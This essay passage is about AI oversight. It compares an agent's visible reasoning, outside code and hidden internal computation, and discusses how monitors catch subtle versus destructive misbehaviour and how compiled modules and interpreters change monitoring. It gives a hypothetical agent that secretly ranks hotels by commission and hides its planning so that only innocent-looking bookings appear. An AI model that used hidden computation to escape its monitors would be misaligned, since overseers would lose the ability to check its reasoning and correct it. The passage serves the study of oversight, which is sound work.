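Suppose a company lets an agent book business trips for up to 500 euros and requires a manager's approval above that. The agent could compare ten hotels in its visible reasoning, ten thousand in Python, or ten thousand in its own layers. In each case it makes the booking through a tool call, so the limit still applies.

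The company does lose some control over the search. If the agent sends Python code to an outside interpreter, someone can check the code first and refuse to run it if they notice that it ranks hotels by commission instead of price. They can also limit how long it runs. If the agent does the same search in hidden vectors, the first thing the company sees is a normal-looking booking for 480 euros.

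OpenAI's results suggest that hidden planning is most worrying when each resulting action looks innocent. OpenAI expects monitors to catch many highly destructive actions from the actions alone, because something like deleting a company's data is suspicious whatever the model was thinking. Subtle misbehaviour is harder to catch, and in OpenAI's ordinary tests monitors did much better when they could also read the model's reasoning.

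Limits on a model's actions also don't cover what people do with its output. If an engineer installs code the model wrote, or a manager follows its advice, the model needs no permission. The engineer can test the code and the manager can ask for reasons, but a recommendation from a million-step search may be hard to check unless, like a finished Sudoku, it is easy to verify without repeating the search.

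### Modules with a known job

Compiled modules could make some of this oversight easier, because the developer knows what each one should do and where it is in the network. Sah's arithmetic circuit has its own entries in the vectors, so a monitor could record when it switched on, which numbers it received and what it returned. Papailiopoulos's modules leave the model's output unchanged until something triggers them, so an overseer could remove one and see how the answer changes. OpenAI is looking into monitoring models' internal numbers as an alternative to reading their reasoning. Such monitoring is much simpler when someone chose what the numbers mean.

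However, each module also reduces the model's need to write out its work. A model that used to multiply two large numbers line by line can now state the product at once. This hardly matters for multiplication, where anyone can check the result, but it would matter for a module that plans or searches, because Korbak and colleagues expect those computations to appear in the text when a task is hard. A record of the module's inputs and outputs would replace some of the missing text, but it wouldn't show why the model used the module.

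Knowing what a built-in component does also helps an overseer much less when the component is an interpreter than when it is a calculator, because an interpreter runs whatever program it receives. An overseer who knows that Qwenputer contains a RISC-V processor still has to find out what the processor is running, and Qwen may have written that program a moment earlier. To make this possible, the serving software would have to save each program and its inputs so that an ordinary interpreter could rerun them, which is the same record that a well-logged tool call leaves.
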